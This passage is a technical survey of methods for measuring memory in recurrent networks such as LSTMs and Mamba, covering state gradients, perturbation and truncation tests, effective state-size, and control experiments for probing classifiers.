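The state gradient is the derivative of the current state with respect to the input $k$ steps back. It gives the change in each component of $h_t$ per unit of a very small change in each component of $x_{t-k}$. The input reaches $h_t$ only through the states in between, so the chain rule turns the derivative into a product:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_{t-k}} = J_t\, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{t-k+1}\, \frac{\partial h_{t-k}}{\partial x_{t-k}}, \qquad J_s = \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}$$

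The matrix $J_s$ is the Jacobian of a single step. In the simple recurrent network it is

$$J_s = \text{diag}(1 - h_s^2)\, U$$

where $U$ contains the recurrent weights and the diagonal matrix contains the slope of tanh for each unit. The slope is 1 if the unit's output is 0, and close to 0 if the unit is saturated.

Such a product usually shrinks or grows exponentially with $k$. With a single unit, it is a product of $k$ numbers. If each is 0.9, the product after 50 steps is 0.005, and if each is 1.1, it is 117. It stays level only if the logarithms of the factors average zero, which rarely happens by chance. With many units, if each Jacobian multiplies the length of any vector by at most $\gamma < 1$, the gradient shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^k$.

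The same products appear in training, where the network adjusts its weights using derivatives of its errors. If the products vanish, the network gets almost no signal for learning to keep a distant input. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described this problem in 1994, and the LSTM was designed to reduce it.

#### The LSTM's forget gates

In an LSTM, old cell content reaches the current cell directly through the forget gates, which multiply it at every step:

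$$\left.\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-k}}\right|_{\text{direct}} = \text{diag}(f_t \odot f_{t-1} \odot \dots \odot f_{t-k+1})$$

If a component's gate stays at a constant value $f$, the factor is

$$f^k = e^{-k/\tau}, \qquad \tau = -\frac{1}{\ln f}$$

The time constant $\tau$ is the number of steps after which about 37% of the content is left. It is about 9.5 steps for $f = 0.9$ and 99.5 for $f = 0.99$. (The half-life is 0.69 times as long.)

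Real gates change from step to step, and a single low value can erase almost everything stored. Suppose a gate is at 0.99 for 99 steps and at 0.01 for one. The product of these values is 0.004, but using the average gate value of 0.98 at every step would give about 0.135. Researchers who estimate a time constant from recorded gates should therefore average the logarithms of the gate values.

The direct path is only part of the Jacobian. The input gate, the forget gate and the candidate content all depend on the previous hidden state, which in turn depends on the previous cell state. Over one step,

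$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = \text{diag}(f_t) + B_t\, \text{diag}\!\left(o_{t-1} \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_{t-1})\right)$$

where $B_t$ is the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$. Over several steps, further paths run through the output gate. An LSTM can use these paths to copy a value from one cell component to another before erasing the first, so a short time constant does not prove that the value is gone. A long one does not prove that it is still readable either. The input gate may never have let it in, or newer content may have buried it.

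### What the gradients of a language model show

Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, measured the complete gradient in an LSTM with 256 cells. They had trained it to predict the next word on 900,000 words of newspaper text. The network represents each word by a vector of 64 numbers, its embedding. For each lag, they calculated the gradient of the cell state with respect to the embedding at every position in the validation text, averaged the resulting matrices, and applied singular value decomposition:

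$$\bar{G}_k = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

The vector $v_1$ is the direction in embedding space along which a small change moves the state most, $u_1$ is the direction in which the state moves, and the singular value $\sigma_1$ is how far it moves per unit of change. The method requires no labels, so it can reveal that the state depends on properties a researcher would not have thought to probe for.

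The singular values fell sharply over about the first five words but were still slightly above zero after nearly 30. The largest value fell more slowly than their sum, so at long lags the state depended on fewer properties of the word.

Pronouns had the largest $\sigma_1$, at 1.95, followed by nouns (1.66), verbs (1.65) and adjectives (1.57), with adverbs, conjunctions and prepositions at 1.44. These values are for lag 0, so they measure only how strongly a word affects the state when the network reads it, although Verwimp and colleagues describe them as a ranking of how well the network remembers the classes.

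#### Why the gradients need normalising

The size of a gradient also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every embedding were ten times larger and the input weights ten times smaller, the network would compute the same states, but its state gradients would be a tenth of the size. The gradient for a single property, such as singular versus plural, can likewise be small if the network encodes that property as a large step in embedding space.

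In the journal extension of this work, Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq, in *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, therefore rescale the embeddings so that they have equal variance in every direction. If $D D^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the normalised gradient is

$$\bar{G}_{\text{norm}} = \bar{G} D$$

Normalisation can reverse a comparison between models. Before normalisation, $\sigma_1$ at lag 0 was 2.66 for the standard model and 0.55 for a model that used embeddings from a much larger collection of text. After normalisation, the model with those embeddings had the larger value, and its gradient also decayed more slowly.

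The ranking of word classes also changed. Nouns and verbs now came first, pronouns fell behind adjectives and adverbs, and conjunctions, prepositions and determiners came last. The order was the same at lag 49, which makes the new ranking better evidence about memory than the first. Verwimp and colleagues had also trained on longer stretches of text and fixed a preprocessing error, so normalisation may not explain the whole change.

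They then fitted an exponential curve, $\sigma_1 = a e^{-bk}$, to individual words. The fitted $b$ was 0.66 for "the" and 0.11 for "congressional", which correspond to time constants of 1.5 and 9.1 words. In general, rare words had larger gradients that decayed more slowly. At lag 0, 99% of the words that occurred fewer than ten times in training had a $\sigma_1$ of at least 3, while 75% of those that occurred at least 500 times had a $\sigma_1$ below 1.

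Averaging alone could produce much of this difference between rare and frequent words, although it makes sense for a language model to keep "congressional" longer than "the". Gradients that point in different directions in different contexts partly cancel when averaged. Judging by the sizes of the two texts, a word that occurs 500 times in training occurs about 39 times in the validation text, while a very rare word usually occurs once, if at all. Averaging 39 randomly oriented gradients would shrink them by a factor of about six. At longer lags, the gradient depends on more of the words in between, so cancellation probably increases and would make the decay for frequent words look faster. Calculating the singular values for each occurrence before averaging them would avoid the problem.

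#### Training and architecture

The gradients of an LSTM with random weights decayed exponentially. Training made them larger and slower to decay. In a simple recurrent network, $\sigma_1$ was below $10^{-10}$ beyond lag 20, but its test perplexity was 648, compared with 104 for the LSTM, so it had hardly learned the task.

A longer memory by this measure does not imply a better model. Verwimp and colleagues trained the same LSTM on 2 million and on 100 million words of Wikipedia. Training on the larger text reduced test perplexity from 112 to 42, but also made $\sigma_1$ decay faster.

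### Changing the inputs

A perturbation test runs the network on the original sequence and on an altered one, then compares the later states or outputs. For a tiny change, it gives the same information as the gradient. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but a researcher can replace, delete or shuffle them. Comparing states shows whether the network still carries a trace of the change, while comparing outputs shows whether that trace affects its predictions.

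In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) gave a three-layer LSTM language model only the most recent words and compared its perplexity with the value for unlimited context. The two were within 1% of each other at about 150 words of newspaper text or 250 of Wikipedia, so they conclude that the model uses about 200 words on average. The number depended heavily on the word being predicted. The last ten words were enough for determiners such as "the", while infrequent words benefited from more than 200.

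They also shuffled words within 20-word windows. This hurt predictions considerably when the window covered the most recent 20 words, and much less when it was further back. Shuffling everything beyond the last 50 words had no effect, but replacing it with unrelated text did. The model therefore uses something like the topic of distant words, but not their order.

Another experiment on the newspaper text supports this. For words whose only earlier appearances were more than 50 words back, deleting only those appearances raised perplexity on the words by 2%, while deleting all text more than 50 words back raised it by 12%. For words that had appeared within the last 50, deleting the earlier appearances raised perplexity by almost 9%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by about 3.5%.

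As with the blind navigation agents, a mismatch with training can make such tests overstate how much the model relies on the missing inputs, so Khandelwal and colleagues call their losses upper bounds. Cutting the context to 13 words raised their model's perplexity by 25%, but in a 2017 study an LSTM trained with that limit was only about 8% worse than one with unlimited context. Other differences in training may explain some of the gap. The tests can also understate memory. Removing one of two distant words that carry the same information may change nothing, and the state may encode the order of distant words in a form that the output layer ignores.

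#### Modern recurrent models on long inputs

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, used a truncation test to find out why models such as Mamba often fail on texts longer than those in their training. They define Effective Remembrance as the difference between the model's predictions with and without the tokens before position $t$. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads.)

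$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} \left| q(v \mid x_{0:T}) - q(v \mid x_{t:T}) \right|$$

Here $q(v \mid \cdot)$ is the predicted probability that the next token is $v$, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, removing the initial tokens substantially changed the predictions at position 8,192, even though the first few tokens of ordinary text should hardly matter thousands of tokens later.

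This pattern is a fault, because models that show it also predict long texts badly. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute it to states that did not occur in training. In a smaller Mamba-2 model, the standard deviation of the state's values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. When they briefly trained models further, starting each sequence from the final state of another instead of from zero, the dependence on early tokens largely disappeared. About 500 steps of this training were enough for models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens to handle sequences of 128,000.

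High Effective Remembrance does not mean that the state holds a readable copy of the early tokens. Truncation removes those tokens, but it also changes where the state starts from zero, and an unstable model might react to that change alone. Replacing the early tokens with other text of the same length would help distinguish the two effects.

### Copying, adding and recalling

In the classic copying task, a network reads a few random symbols, then a long run of blanks, and must reproduce the symbols in order after a marker. With ten symbols from an alphabet of eight, there are $8^{10}$ possible strings, so a network that copies perfectly carries 30 bits across the delay. The blanks contain no information about the string, so the network can only get the answer from its state.

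The adding task tests whether a network can select which inputs to remember. At each step the network reads a random number between 0 and 1 and a flag. The flag is on for two of the numbers, and at the end the network has to output their sum. Always answering 1 gives a mean squared error of 1/6, or 0.167. A network that remembers only one of the two numbers can reduce this to 0.083, so an error below 0.167 does not show that it remembers both.

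Success at a delay of 500 steps proves that the network can retain and use the required information for that long on those inputs, but not that a network trained on text does so. The copying task is also fairly undemanding, because the network doesn't need to store anything new during the blanks. The adding task requires the network to ignore irrelevant inputs, but the network can solve it by keeping a single running sum.

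Illium, Schillman and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to read 10 to 15 random numbers and output the $p$th from last. The network does not know in advance when the sequence will end, so it has to remember the last $p$ numbers at every step. A simple recurrent network with one layer of $n$ units could learn to recall the $n$th number from the end, but for numbers further back, its performance soon approached that of always answering 0.5. This matches the theoretical limit of one input per unit, counting the current input.

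LSTMs and GRUs of the same size did worse. Illium and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more training. This is plausible because an LSTM can closely approximate a simple recurrent network when its forget gates are near 0 and its other gates are near 1, so a lack of capacity doesn't easily explain its lower score.

When all sequences had exactly ten numbers, a network with two units could recall the first. It could learn to keep that number and discard the others. The limit of $n$ therefore applies to how many numbers the network can hold at once, not to how long it can hold one.

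#### When training hides capacity

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, tested how much training affects such scores. In their main task, a model reads pairs of tokens, such as A 6, C 7 and D 2, and then has to recall the partners of several tokens. Earlier work had concluded that recurrent models need a state about as large as the sequence is long. In more than 3,000 training runs, they found that Mamba could solve the task with a much smaller state, but only in a narrow range of learning rates (which set the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). Outside that range its accuracy was close to zero, so a search over a few widely spaced learning rates could easily miss the range and make the model look incapable.

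They argue that recurrent models differ from transformers mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can represent. This fits Mamba's results on the recall task well, but it goes too far as a general claim, because a fixed-size state must fail once there are enough pairs to remember. Hyena, another recurrent model in their tests, also remained well behind at small sizes after careful tuning.

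*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that Mamba recalls items from the beginning and end of a list better than those in the middle, a pattern that a single half-life cannot describe. The paper attributes part of this pattern to a few channels that forget slowly.

### Effective state-size

A failed task does not reveal whether the state was too small or the network never learned to use it. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, propose a measure that helps to distinguish the two. It applies to layers whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, $y = Tu$, where the weights in $T$ may themselves depend on the inputs. For a recurrent layer of this kind, the weight of input $j$ in a later output $i$ is

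$$T_{ij} = C_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$$

where $B_j$ writes the input into the state, the matrices $A$ carry it forward, and $C_i$ reads it out. In Mamba, each $A$ depends on the input but not on the previous state. The product therefore covers every path from an old state to a new one within the layer, unlike the LSTM's product of forget gates.

Let $H_i$ be the block of $T$ that connects all inputs before step $i$ to all outputs from step $i$ onwards. The effective state-size at step $i$ is the rank of this block. Earlier inputs affect later outputs only through the state, so the rank cannot exceed the number of state components. If the weights do not depend on the inputs, the rank is exactly the size of the smallest state that could produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Two components that always hold the same number count as one, as they did for memory capacity. A component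 that affects no output counts as zero, even if a probe could decode a past input from it.

In practice, rounding errors make nearly every matrix look full-rank. Parnichkun and colleagues therefore either count the singular values above a chosen tolerance or calculate an effective rank:

$$\text{ESS} = \exp\left(-\sum_m p_m \ln p_m\right), \qquad p_m = \frac{\sigma_m}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Two equal singular values give 2. Values of 1 and 0.01 give 1.06, because the second direction contributes very little.

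They trained many small models on recall tasks like Okpekpe and Orvieto's. Effective state-size, divided by the number of pairs to remember, correlated with accuracy much more closely than nominal state size did. It also separated two kinds of failure. Models with only 8 state components used nearly all of them and still failed on hard tasks, so they needed a larger state. Some models with large states failed on tasks with 128 pairs while using only a small part of their state. In principle, better training or initial weights could fix the second kind.

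Parnichkun and colleagues also measured the effective state-size of Falcon Mamba 7B, a large language model. The measure dropped at the tokens that separate one text from the next, as one would expect if the model discards information that is no longer useful.

For models like Mamba, whose weights depend on the inputs, effective state-size is a lower bound on the state an equivalent recurrent layer would need. The calculation treats the weights as fixed for a given sequence, so it misses any effect an input has by changing the weights. It also combines all lags and does not measure what is remembered.

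### Disagreements with decoders

The three small examples in the table show how far these measures can differ from a decoder's score. In each, a network received an input of +1 or −1 ten steps earlier.

| Network | State gradient | R² of a linear probe | Change in output if the input's sign is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, $h_t = 0.99\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, with random inputs of ±1 at every step | 0.90 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
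| One unit, $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t)$, starting at 0, with zero input afterwards | about $10^{-15}$ | 1 | 2.0 |
| Delay line of 11 units, with an output that reads only the first | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first network mixes hundreds of inputs into one number, which lowers the probe's score but not the gradient.

The second network stores the sign of its input almost permanently. Its state settles at 0.995 or −0.995, where tanh is nearly flat, so a tiny change to the old input has almost no effect. Reversing the input's sign would switch the state from one value to the other, but the gradient doesn't capture this because it only describes tiny changes. In the third network, a decoder recovers the old input perfectly, although the output doesn't depend on it. Effective state-size wouldn't count this input either, and a perturbation test would show its effect on the state but none on the output.

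Verwimp and colleagues compared gradients with a decoder on a trained LSTM. Their artificial sequences contain a random token, fifteen copies of an earlier token, another random token, and then fifteen copies of the first random token. The network has to remember that first random token for 16 steps before predicting its first copy. The decoder, a linear classifier, could identify the token accurately from the cell state throughout this wait and until the copies ended, but the gradient fell at first and rose again as the time to use the token approached.

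The rise probably occurred because the network changed how it encoded the token so that the output layer could use it. The state cannot have regained lost information, because the tokens in between reveal nothing about the first one. After 32 steps, when the token no longer mattered, the classifier's accuracy fell to just above chance and only a small gradient remained.

Some measures that need no probe do not isolate memory. In *Assessing the Memory Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues compare the region spanned by a sentence's word vectors with the region spanned by the network's hidden states, and treat a large overlap as a sign of good memory. But a network that copied each word vector into its state and forgot all previous ones would have a perfect overlap.

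Decoders remain useful for finding out what information a state has lost. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trained networks to reconstruct the input text from Mamba's hidden states. The reconstructions lost far more information about mathematical tokens, names of organisations and non-standard dialects of English than about other text. A gradient could not have shown this, because a word can affect the state strongly without leaving enough information to identify it. However, the reconstruction errors may partly reflect the decoder's difficulty with unusual text, so they do not directly measure what Mamba forgot.

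## Controls: what a probe scores without learned memory

A decoder can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned to remember. It may have learned the answers from its own training labels. It might also score just as well using an untrained network's states, the recent inputs, or some other variable that the trained network's state encodes. Researchers can test each of these explanations with a separate control experiment.

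### The probe learned the task itself

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's states encode each word's part of speech. A probe with enough weights could identify the word from its state and output the tag that word had in the training data. It would score well even if the states encoded only the word's identity and nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how well a probe can memorise by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only predict them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Apart from lucky guesses, its accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in the training data. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real grammatical tags minus its accuracy on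 the random ones.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model built from two layers of bidirectional LSTMs. The table shows the first layer's results in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorising words. Reducing the nonlinear probe to ten units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, a popular way to constrain probes by randomly switching off parts of them during training, did not reliably help.

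On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random version. A bilinear probe, which is simpler, scored 89.0% and 82.4%, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, which in its table belongs to a probe trained with dropout.)

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but not that it did. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but the network may not have learned to encode it. Hewitt and Liang also probed a randomly weighted LSTM that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe on its states reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. Much of the information about grammar evidently came from the word vectors.

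Pimentel and colleagues object that a lookup table is the best possible way to solve such a control task. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising many words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. Its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

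The objection has merit, because the control task is easier for every probe when words are easy to identify from the state. Hewitt and Liang rely on this themselves when they compare ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because words are harder to identify from the second layer. Selectivity therefore depends on both the state and the probe, and is easiest to interpret when different probes are compared on the same states.

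#### Control labels for sequences

Control tasks assign a random label to each word in a vocabulary. Soil moisture and speed have no vocabulary, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of words. For sequences, the researcher has to look for other information a probe could exploit, often the position in the sequence.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUC than those trained on shuffled labels, by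 an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they must have used more than the position.

The control in *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole series of labels between sequences. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes scored about 0.24, the same as guessing from position alone, while the real probes scored 1.000. This design suits memory studies well because shuffling a smooth quantity timestep by timestep would turn it into a jagged series that no slowly changing state could match, making the control too easy to beat. Lees and colleagues also kept each series intact when they paired states with the soil moisture of another catchment.

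### Any recurrent network would keep the information

Almost every random linear network has full memory capacity, so a network does not need training to retain its inputs. To find out what training contributes, researchers fit the same probe to the same architecture with random weights.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared untrained LSTMs with LSTMs trained on four tasks: predicting the next word, translating, predicting neighbouring sentences and reproducing the input. They fitted nonlinear probes for part of speech and for supertags, more than 1,300 categories that describe how a word combines with the words around it. They also varied the amount of labelled data used to train the probes. The table gives percentage accuracies for the best layer of an untrained LSTM, the best bidirectional language model, and a rule that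 gives each word its most frequent tag.

| Probe's training data | Part of speech: untrained | Trained | Word alone | Supertags: untrained | Trained | Word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained network came within about three points of the trained one on part-of-speech tagging. With 1% of the data, it did worse than the rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on untrained networks were recognising neighbouring words and memorising which combinations go with which tags. To check, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of steps away, and probes on the untrained LSTMs did better than those on any trained one.

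Training had therefore made grammar easier to read from the state and exact words harder. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the trained networks' tagging scores depend on more than word identity. This is reasonable, but their word-identity test included only words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the text. That excludes words such as "the" and "of", which are probably among the most useful neighbours for tagging.

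A network that retains a word for five steps may retain it less well than it did before training, so its retention curve needs to be compared with that of an untrained network. If the trained network's curve is higher at some lag, training has either preserved more of the input or made it easier for the probe to read.

A probe's score on an untrained network depends on how the researcher chooses the random weights. Zhang and Bowman used small weights and set all biases to zero, which puts an LSTM's forget gates near 0.5. Its cells then lose about half of their old content at every step. With a forget-gate bias of 3, the gates would be near 0.95 and the half-life would be about 14 steps. The fairest baseline uses the initial weights from which training started and repeats the comparison with several random seeds. The score also depends on which parts of the network are random. Hewitt and Liang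 kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so their comparison measures only what training added to the recurrent layers.

### The quantity is visible in the recent inputs

A probe's score on the hidden state is not evidence of memory if a probe fitted directly to the current input, or the last few inputs, scores just as well. The most-frequent-tag rule in the table above is a simple example of such a control. It uses only the current word and gets 89.9% of the tags right.

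Pimentel and colleagues measure what a representation adds to such a baseline by the gain

$$G = I(T; R) - I(T; c(R))$$

where $T$ is the tag, $R$ is the network's vector, and the control function $c$ removes the context from the vector and leaves only the word. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. BERT's vector reduces it to 0.23 bits, which looks impressive until one sees that a fixed vector for the word, without any context, reduces it to 0.39. The gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty.

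In six of the eleven languages the estimated gain was negative, for example −0.13 bits in Turkish. A true gain cannot be negative, because everything in $c(R)$ is also in $R$. The estimates came out negative because the probe on BERT's vectors fell further short of a perfect probe than the probe on the fixed vectors did. Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions as an alternative to control tasks, but *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two are equivalent if the control is randomised.

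A recurrent state may not contain the recent inputs in full, so it is better to give them to both probes. For the last $m$ inputs, the gain in R² is

$$G_m = R^2(x_{t-m+1}, \dots, x_t, h_t) - R^2(x_{t-m+1}, \dots, x_t)$$

If the gain on held-out data is positive, the state adds something to these inputs. This may be older information, or it may be a nonlinear function of the same inputs, such as the product of the last two, which a linear probe on the inputs cannot compute. To tell these apart, the researcher should also try a nonlinear probe on the inputs. Repeating the comparison with larger $m$ then shows roughly how far back the useful information lies.

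The Great Plains study's regression on recent weather was a control of this kind, but the driving study's principal components were not, because they include the whole manoeuvre.

Sometimes the inputs reveal the label because of how the researcher collected the data. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect from a language model's internal states whether its training data included a set of test questions. He points out that a probe will use any difference between texts in the training data and texts outside it. Das and co-authors had found that, on several common test sets, even a classifier with no access to the language model could distinguish the two groups, because the texts differed in date, and therefore in topic and style.

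Braun subtracts an estimate of this effect from the probe's score, but the estimate has its own error. When he repeated it with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as his significance test had allowed for. Accounting for this raised his only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The error bar on a gain should therefore include the uncertainty in the baseline.

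### The state holds a correlated quantity

A controller that sees only part of a system needs memory to infer the rest. Its hidden state is usually seen as an estimate of the system's true state. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a controller needs only the co-state, a vector that gives the rate at which future cost changes with each variable of the system. But the co-state depends on the system's state. In the simplest case, a linear system with quadratic costs, it is a fixed matrix times the state, so any network that tracked the state perfectly would also get a perfect score for the co-state.

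They tested the idea on the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified model of a nerve cell, in which the controller observes only the voltage. They calculated 500 optimal trajectories with their exact co-states, trained recurrent networks with 64 hidden units to control the system, and fitted a linear probe for the co-state on 80% of the trajectories. Their baseline, a linear map from the true state to the co-state, reached an R² of 0.870. They recalculated this baseline for the states each network visited.

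The table shows the probe's R² on the other 20% of trajectories and its difference from the baseline. S6 is the recurrent layer used in Mamba. The second pair of columns gives results from training with an additional term that pushed the hidden state towards an estimate of the co-state.

| Network | R², trained on reward only | Difference | R², with co-state training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
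| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

The baseline shows that a network that only tracked the state could match the GRU's 0.870, so that score is not good evidence that the GRU learned to represent the co-state. Trained on reward alone, S6 explains about a third of the variance that the baseline leaves unexplained. Three other designs came within 0.024 of the baseline. Leeftink and colleagues conclude that tracking the state is not enough to explain the scores above the baseline.

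This conclusion depends on the baseline being linear. In a nonlinear system, the co-state is generally a nonlinear function of the state. The paper notes that, on an optimal trajectory, the state and the time together determine the co-state. A sufficiently flexible probe given both would predict it almost perfectly, and the hidden state could add nothing. The positive differences show that the hidden state makes the co-state easier to read linearly, not that it contains information beyond the state. Untrained networks also compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, so running the same comparison on them would show how much of the difference is due to training.

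Subtracting one probe's score from another's can also hide a gain. The LSTM tracked the true state rather poorly, with an R² of 0.810. Its hidden state predicts the co-state less well than the true state does, but it might still add useful information to the true state. A probe fit to both states together could be compared with one fit to the true state alone to test this, as with the recent inputs above.

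### Neighbouring timesteps are nearly copies

If a state and a target both change slowly, most timesteps repeat information from earlier ones, so ten thousand timesteps give a probe far fewer than ten thousand independent examples.

Take two series $a_t$ and $b_t$ that are independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In both, values $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.95^k$. Over $n$ steps, the correlation that a researcher measures between the series is roughly

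$$r \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t b_t$$

It averages zero, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t} 0.95^{|s-t|}\cdot 0.95^{|s-t|} \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.9025^k\right) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1.9025}{0.0975} \approx \frac{19.5}{n}$$

For independent pairs, the variance would be $1/n$. The 10,000 steps therefore carry about as much evidence on the correlation as 10,000/19.5, or roughly 500, independent pairs. The standard error is 0.044 instead of the 0.01 expected for 10,000 independent pairs, so a measured correlation of 0.05 is just over one standard error from zero rather than five.

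The problem grows with the number of components. A linear probe on 64 uncorrelated components that all change this slowly would reach an R² of about 0.12 on the training data by chance. With 10,000 independent samples, it would reach 0.006.

Testing on held-out data does not prevent inflated scores if the researcher splits the data by timestep. For example, a probe might find the most similar state in its training data and return the target value stored with it. If the states drift smoothly, that state will usually come from the step just before or after. If targets one step apart have a correlation of 0.95, the mean squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.95), or 0.10 of the target's variance. The probe would then reach an R² of about 0.90 even though the target has nothing to do with the network.

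Splitting by whole trajectories, as Leeftink and colleagues did, prevents this. If there is only one long recording, the researcher can leave a gap between the training and test periods. If the correlation is 0.95 per step, it drops below 0.05 after 59 steps. Error bars should also come from resampling whole trajectories, though even these may not be independent, for example if they come from the same storm or house.

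Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to choose a dataset size for comparing two probes. The researcher runs a small pilot study, then uses a theorem from learning theory to find how much data would keep each probe's error below half the difference seen in the pilot. In their example, a probe on 4,096 components needs about 40,000 independent samples for an error of at most 0.05.

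That figure comes from a counting mistake. The theorem's sample requirement depends on the number of possible probes, which they calculate as $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$. But if each of 4,097 weights can take $2^{32}$ values, there are $(2^{32})^{4097}$ possible probes, and the requirement rises to about 73 million samples. In their experiments, the recommended sizes were still enough to detect real differences more than 80% of the time, so the method may be a useful rule of thumb, but it gives no guarantee. It also assumes independent samples, and a slowly changing series provides fewer effective samples than it has timesteps.

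### A perfect probe would measure only the input

The controls above compare one imperfect probe with another. Pimentel and colleagues showed that perfect probes would reveal nothing about the network, because vectors that are unique to each input contain exactly as much information as the input does. The gain over probing the word alone would then measure only the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word, which is a property of the language.

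The argument has a striking consequence for memory. Consider a single unit that receives 0 or 1 at random:

$$h_t = \tfrac{1}{3} h_{t-1} + x_t$$

The old inputs can add up to at most 0.5, so the state is at least 1 if the latest input was 1, and at most 0.5 if it was 0. A decoder can read off the latest input, subtract it, multiply the rest by three and repeat. This recovers each earlier input without error for about 30 steps, after which the computer's rounding causes mistakes. A linear probe has an R² of 0.89 for the latest input, 0.10 for the one before and 0.01 for the one before that. The perfect decoder's retention curve is flat, and it would also be flat for many other networks, trained or not.

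Pimentel and colleagues accept the reply that ease of extraction matters. In the unit above, a linear output layer could do almost nothing with an input from five steps ago, even though a perfect decoder could recover it. They add that ease cannot be measured simply by counting a probe's layers, because a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough.

#### Description length

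Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. Suppose a sender knows the states and their labels, a receiver knows only the states, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online code, they proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without using the states, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ categories.
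2. Both sides train the same probe on these labels.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 6.6 bits for 0.01.
4. Both sides retrain the probe on all labels sent so far, and continue until the receiver has every label.

With blocks that end at labels $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

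$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. If the probe needs many examples before it predicts well, the early blocks are expensive. The code thus captures in one number what Zhang and Bowman found by giving their probes 1%, 10% and 100% of the data. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights as well, so that a complicated probe costs more.

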